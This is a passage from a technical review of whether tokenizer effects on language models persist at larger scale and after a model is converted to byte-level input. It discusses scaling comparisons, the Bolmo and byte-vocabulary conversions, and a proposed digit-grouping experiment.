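The models that kept a benefit from temporary token markers had 1.7 billion parameters, and most other tokenizer comparisons used smaller models. Commercial models are far larger and train on far more text. Singh and Strouse could only guess from results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that scale lets a model override its tokenizer's bias. Several studies have since trained models at more than one size. Other studies replaced the tokenizer of a trained model, which tests more directly whether the model's abilities depend on the tokens it learned from.

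### A gap that closes and a gap that is cheap to overcome

A difference between two tokenizers can shrink without the worse one becoming any less costly. Suppose a model with tokenizer B always needs 20% more text than one with tokenizer A to reach the same loss. Suppose also that the part of the loss that training can remove halves with every tenfold increase in text. (All these numbers are invented.)

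| Training text | Removable loss left, A | Removable loss left, B | Gap | Extra text B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 0.400 | 0.423 | 0.023 | 20 GB |
| 1,000 GB | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.011 | 200 GB |
| 10,000 GB | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.006 | 2,000 GB |

The gap in loss nearly disappears, but the developer using tokenizer B still needs 20% more text. If the gap had stayed at 0.023, closing it would have taken a growing proportion of extra text, because each additional gigabyte lowers the loss by less. At 10,000 GB, B would then need about 2.3 times as much text as A. The tokenizer has stopped mattering only if the extra training needed also falls towards zero.

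The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much extra text would close some of the gaps described earlier. At the rate at which extra text improved the scores in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, making up for SuperBPE's disadvantage of 0.013 bits per byte would take 1.4 to 2 times as much text, and making up for the 0.039 disadvantage of a vocabulary built only from English would take 2.6 to 7.6 times as much. The rate was measured in small models and is extrapolated here well beyond the original runs, so only the order of magnitude of these figures is informative.

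### One tokenizer at three sizes

Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and tested them on the altered questions described earlier. The sizes don't include the embedding tables.

| Parameters | Original questions correct | Average drop | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
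| 1 billion | 87% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 93% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The largest model answered more of the original questions correctly but lost nearly as large a share of its accuracy as smaller models did when the text changed. The difference between 0.26 and 0.22 is about as large as chance could produce. The improvement on noisy text in other languages is probably real, since three runs of the 1-billion-parameter model with different starting values had drops between 0.24 and 0.29. Decorative letters hurt accuracy as much at 7 billion parameters as at 300 million.

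Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does, but the experiment can't establish this because all three models have the same tokenizer. It shows that a weakness persists in larger models, but that weakness might be common to all tokenizers. To find out whether TokenMonster's advantage over Llama's tokenizer also persists, researchers would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model with each.

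### Companies' models with the same tokenizers

The same team also tested models that companies had released, many of which use tokenizers from the controlled comparison. These models trained for much longer. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as the controlled models.

| Tokenizer | Average drop, controlled model | Smaller released model | Larger released model |
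|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 (2B) | 0.13 (9B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.26 | 0.21 (1B) | 0.19 (8B) |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.17 (1.7B) | 0.11 (8B) |
| Aya | 0.26 | | 0.16 (8B) |

The table is evidence against the tokenizer being the dominant factor. The four controlled models had the same average drop, while the released models of 8 or 9 billion parameters ranged from 0.11 to 0.19. Something other than the tokenizer, such as the training text or the amount of training, must account for most of that range. The released models' improvement over the controlled models is also as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues, however, call this improvement modest and see it as further evidence that the tokenizer dominates.

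Gemma 2 2B answered 85% of the original questions correctly, compared with 86% for the controlled model that uses its tokenizer. Low accuracy on the original questions can make a model look robust, but it doesn't explain Gemma's result. Part of the result may be due to how the questions were selected. The controlled models tended to get them right, which probably exaggerates those models' drops in accuracy.

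One tokenizer effect did carry over clearly. XGLM's tokenizer converts many decorative letters to plain ones, and Unicode styling produced a drop of 0.11 in both the controlled model and the XGLM model that Meta released. The other multilingual models had drops between 0.30 and 0.63. Qwen3 8B had the smallest of these, although its tokenizer makes no such conversion, and the controlled model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.57. More training or more varied text can therefore teach a model much of what the conversion provides, but Qwen3 8B's drop was still larger than XGLM's.

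### Whether tokenizers keep their order

Comparing several tokenizers at each model size is a better test of whether the effects last. Meister compared 18 tokenizers at four model sizes, ranking them at each size by bits per byte on held-out text. Kendall's τ (tau) measures how closely two of these rankings agree. It is the share of the 153 tokenizer pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

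| Model sizes compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 222 million and 381 million | 0.88 | 9 |
| 381 million and 596 million | 0.92 | 6 |
| 596 million and 1.27 billion | 0.75 | 19 |
| 222 million and 1.27 billion | 0.77 | 18 |

Most of the ranking of tokenizers stayed the same when model size increased nearly sixfold, so the differences between tokenizers were not confined to very small models. But agreement between the rankings was lowest for the last increase in size, and Meister warns developers against choosing a tokenizer from small models alone. Some of the changes in rank probably mean little, because several of the largest models differ by less than the variation between seeds.

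The rankings also don't show how large the gaps were, so they can't show whether the gaps shrank. They don't isolate the effect of model size either, because larger models trained for longer, with 3.5 billion tokens at 596 million parameters and 9.2 billion at 1.27 billion. Meister tested longer training separately by training the models for five tokenizers on another 10 billion tokens. All five models improved, and their order by bits per byte stayed the same. This only doubled the training, though, and commercial models train on hundreds of times as much text.

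Lotz and colleagues used the same training text at both model sizes, so their comparison isolates the effect of size better. With each of six tokenizers, they trained one model of roughly 350 million parameters and one of 2.7 billion. They then trained the models further on translation or on summarizing English news. The translation scores measure error, so lower is better, while higher scores are better for summaries.

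| Tokenizer | Translation error, 350M | Translation error, 2.7B | Summaries, 350M | Summaries, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.0 | 7.2 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Falcon | 10.7 | 8.2 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 11.3 | 8.7 | 37.3 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

In translation, only Falcon's and GPT-4's tokenizers swapped ranks (τ = 0.87). The gap between the best tokenizer, Aya 23's, and the worst, GPT-2's, fell from 5.8 points to 2.8. It also shrank in relative terms, as the error with GPT-2's tokenizer went from 67% higher than with Aya 23's to 41% higher.

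Yet the larger model did not make up for GPT-2's tokenizer. It translated worse than the smaller model with Aya 23's tokenizer, even though it needed 1,650 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s and the smaller model needed only 490.

The order of the tokenizers on English tasks did not carry over from the smaller models to the larger ones. The agreement between sizes was −0.07 for summaries and 0.33 for multiple-choice tests, and Lotz and colleagues could not distinguish either from chance. GPT-2's tokenizer, the worst for translation, had the best summary score in the larger models. Each model's score comes from a single pre-training run, so small differences could have changed the order at either size. Language coverage again had the lasting effect. These tests included no long sums.

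### Vocabulary size and bytes at larger scales

Scale may also change which tokenizer is best. Altıntaş and colleagues cite an estimate by Tao and colleagues (2024) that Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. One reason is that a larger output table adds proportionally much less computation to a large model than to a small one. A comparison of small models can therefore favour a vocabulary that would be too small for a large model. Lotz and colleagues give the same reason for not extending their conclusions beyond 2.7 billion parameters.

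*Over-Tokenized Transformer* studied the input vocabulary separately and found that the benefit grew with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling helped by about the same amount. Since a large input table requires hardly any computation, this gain could remain worthwhile in large models.

Byte-level models may perform as well as token-based models at larger scales. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, recent designs that group bytes into longer units, called patches, inside the model match token-based models given the same training computation. This suggests that a large model doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, but it doesn't show that processing every byte separately would work as well.

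### How to convert a trained model to bytes

Changing a model's tokenizer normally leaves the model without learned values for some of the new tokens. Developers can estimate these values from the old ones or train the model further to learn them. In a method called distillation, they train the converted model to imitate the original model's predictions.

Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, into the byte-level model Bolmo in two stages. They kept the original network and added a small network before it and another after it. The one before combines bytes into patches, which the original network processes as it used to process tokens. The one after turns the original network's output back into bytes.

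**Imitating the old tokenizer.** The researchers froze the main network and trained the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens of text (about 43 GB), with three goals:

1. The patches should end where the old tokens ended.
2. Each patch should have the same effect on the main network as the token it replaces. The researchers compared the values that the two produced after the network's first four layers, and trained the input part to reduce the difference.
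3. The output part should give a token's bytes the same combined probability that the original model gave the token. If the original gave "token" a probability of 0.2, the probabilities of its five letters and of a boundary after the n should multiply to 0.2.

The third goal came with an ordinary next-byte prediction loss so that the new parts could already start using spelling information.

The researchers then unfroze the main network and trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens (about 173 GB) to predict bytes and boundaries. They no longer trained it to match Olmo 3's probabilities. This stage used less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget.

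Bolmo came close to Olmo 3's overall performance and did somewhat better on programming and much better on spelling. Its training text included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, which probably contributed to the spelling gain. The researchers also trained the original Olmo 3 on the same 39.3 billion tokens to separate the effects of conversion from those of further training. They attribute most of Bolmo's remaining deficit to the further training rather than to the change to bytes.

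The result is limited evidence about whether tokenizer bias lasts, because Bolmo retains much of the old tokenizer. Its training continued to reward patches that matched the old token boundaries. Bolmo also kept the old embedding table, and it adds to each byte the embedding of the longest old token that ends there. If Olmo 3 had learned a bias from its tokens, little in this setup would have removed it.

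Bolmo was also less robust than one might expect of a byte-level model. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested it on noisy English text, the 7-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.11, about the same as the best of their 14 models. The 1-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.23, worse than any of the 14. They suggest that learned patches may inherit some weaknesses of tokens, but this is only a guess because the models' training differs so much.

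### A conversion without patches

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) described a more radical conversion. (This team is not the one behind the letter-counting studies.) The team cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, from 248,320 entries to 384. The new vocabulary consisted of the 256 bytes, which the old one already contained, and some special symbols. They left the rest of the network unchanged, but it now had to process every byte as a separate unit.

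Training had two stages and used 7.1 GB of text in total. The first stage used dictionary entries for Chinese characters and words, along with general conversations, all written by the original model. The second added Wikipedia articles. The total was about a thirtieth of the text used for Bolmo, but the amount of computation was of the same order of magnitude, because the model is larger and takes a full step for every byte.

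The cut-down model recovered much faster in English than in Chinese. Its English score fell from 4.43 bits per byte before any further training to 0.58 after 100 steps, about the same as the original model's, with 8,700 steps remaining. Its Chinese score fell from 3.02 to 2.02 in those 100 steps and matched the original's 0.78 only late in the second stage. One likely reason Chinese took longer is that the original model had a token for nearly every Chinese character in its training data, so it had hardly ever been trained on Chinese as bytes.

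In a small test after the first stage, the model could not translate any of 12 English technical terms, such as "gradient descent", into Chinese. But it could answer all 12 questions about them in Chinese if the question gave the English term in brackets. It still had the knowledge but could not connect it to the Chinese words. After 3,000 steps of the second stage, it translated all 12 terms correctly.

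The next table compares the finished byte model with the original, with the models' extended reasoning switched off and on.

| Test | Original, off | Bytes, off | Original, on | Bytes, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.8% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 79.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
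| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| CUTE (mostly spelling tasks) | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Finding a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% | 99% | 88% |
| Counting a Chinese character's strokes | 63.0% | 47.0% | 69% | 34% |

The model kept almost all of its mathematical and academic knowledge, though it did worse on word problems with reasoning switched on. It lost the most knowledge about individual Chinese characters. Some of this knowledge may have depended on the learned values for each character's token, which the conversion had deleted. The model did not fully relearn the characters' pronunciations, even though the dictionary entries used in training included them.

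The byte model also lost much of its ability to write in other languages. Zhang and colleagues gave it three short tasks in each of 22 languages. It copied a sentence correctly in all of them, but translated and answered a question acceptably in only 11, or 13 with reasoning, compared with 21 or 22 for the original model. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the byte model answered "Hindi". The researchers attribute the loss to the training text, which was all Chinese and English, rather than to the use of bytes. Even without further training text in those languages, the model could still write French, Russian and Turkish, but not Thai or Hebrew.

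Using bytes also had practical drawbacks. On the same processor, the model generated only a fifth to a quarter as many characters per second. It tended to repeat itself, and on two of the spelling tasks its reasoning often continued until it reached the length limit.

### Which weaknesses go away with the tokens

The spelling results help to separate a tokenizer's effect on the input a model receives from its effect on what the model learns in training. With reasoning switched off, the original Qwen model correctly replaced one letter with another in English words 37.2% of the time, and the byte model did so 71.2% of the time. The text used for the conversion was not made up of such exercises. Much of the weakness therefore came from the tokenized input, and it shrank when the input changed, even though nearly all of the model's training had used tokens.

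The original model could also overcome most of this weakness without changing its tokenizer. With reasoning switched on, its average on the spelling tasks was only 1.8 percentage points lower than the byte model's. The tokenizer still affected how much computation the model used, because it wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens per question to reach that score.

Neither conversion tests whether a model keeps its way of doing arithmetic when the tokens it learned with are replaced. Qwen's tokenizer already gave every digit its own token, so the change to bytes did not alter how numbers were split, and the good mathematics scores are unsurprising for that reason. Bolmo's patches imitate the original token boundaries, including those inside numbers. A better test would convert a model that had learned to add with three-digit tokens so that it read and wrote single digits without grouping them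 internally.

Developers can also make a model less dependent on one segmentation by varying the segmentation during training, as Kudo did with UnigramLM and later researchers did with BPE. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend further research on this method to combine the efficiency of tokens with the robustness of bytes. As described earlier, even a short round of such training helps a finished model read unusual splits, but the model may still have habits it learned from the usual ones. For example, it could recognize a number in any segmentation and still add it by a method suited to left-to-right groups.

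### The decisive comparison

To measure a tokenizer's lasting effects, researchers need to compare a model converted to a new tokenizer with one that used the new tokenizer from the start, with equal total computation. If both models end up with the same abilities and make the same kinds of errors, the old tokenizor had no detectable lasting effect. If the converted model still makes errors typical of the old tokens, the old tokenizer's effect persisted after the change.

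A fair comparison between Bolmo and a model trained on bytes from the start has to count the computation used in the original pre-training, before Bolmo's conversion. The main stage of that conversion took less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget, so the model trained on bytes would need more than a hundred times as much computation as that stage. Such a comparison would be very expensive for a finished commercial model.

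The two conversion studies made comparisons that took less compute. Zhang and colleagues compared their byte model only with the original Qwen model, which had no further training. Minixhofer and colleagues gave the original Olmo 3 the same amount of further training but left its tokens unchanged. They also report that Bolmo, their converted model, scored 16.5 percentage points higher in science and mathematics than BLT 7B, a byte-level model trained from scratch. The two models also differ in training text and design, so the lead mainly shows the value of starting from a strong model.

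A small version of the decisive comparison is feasible. The experiment with temporary token markers, described earlier, came close to one but measured only the loss on ordinary text. To test arithmetic, researchers could switch a model from left-to-right to right-to-left digit grouping halfway through training. The shared vocabulary proposed earlier would let them do this without adding any tokens.

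If the switched model trains on 50 billion tokens with each grouping, the comparison needs two reference models that use right-to-left grouping throughout. One should train on 100 billion tokens, to match the switched model's total training, and the other on 50 billion, to match its training with the new grouping. Each reference model should complete its own learning-rate schedule.

Suppose the longer reference run got 95% of long sums right and the shorter one got 90%. A switched model that also reached 95% would show no sign of its earlier grouping. A score between 90% and 95% could reflect less practice with right-to-left groups. A score clearly below 90% would be evidence of lasting harm, because the switched model would have had as much practice with the new grouping as the shorter reference and twice as much training overall. Errors that began at the fourth digit would point to the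 old grouping as the cause. Researchers should also continue training the switched model and the longer reference to see whether the deficit eventually disappears.
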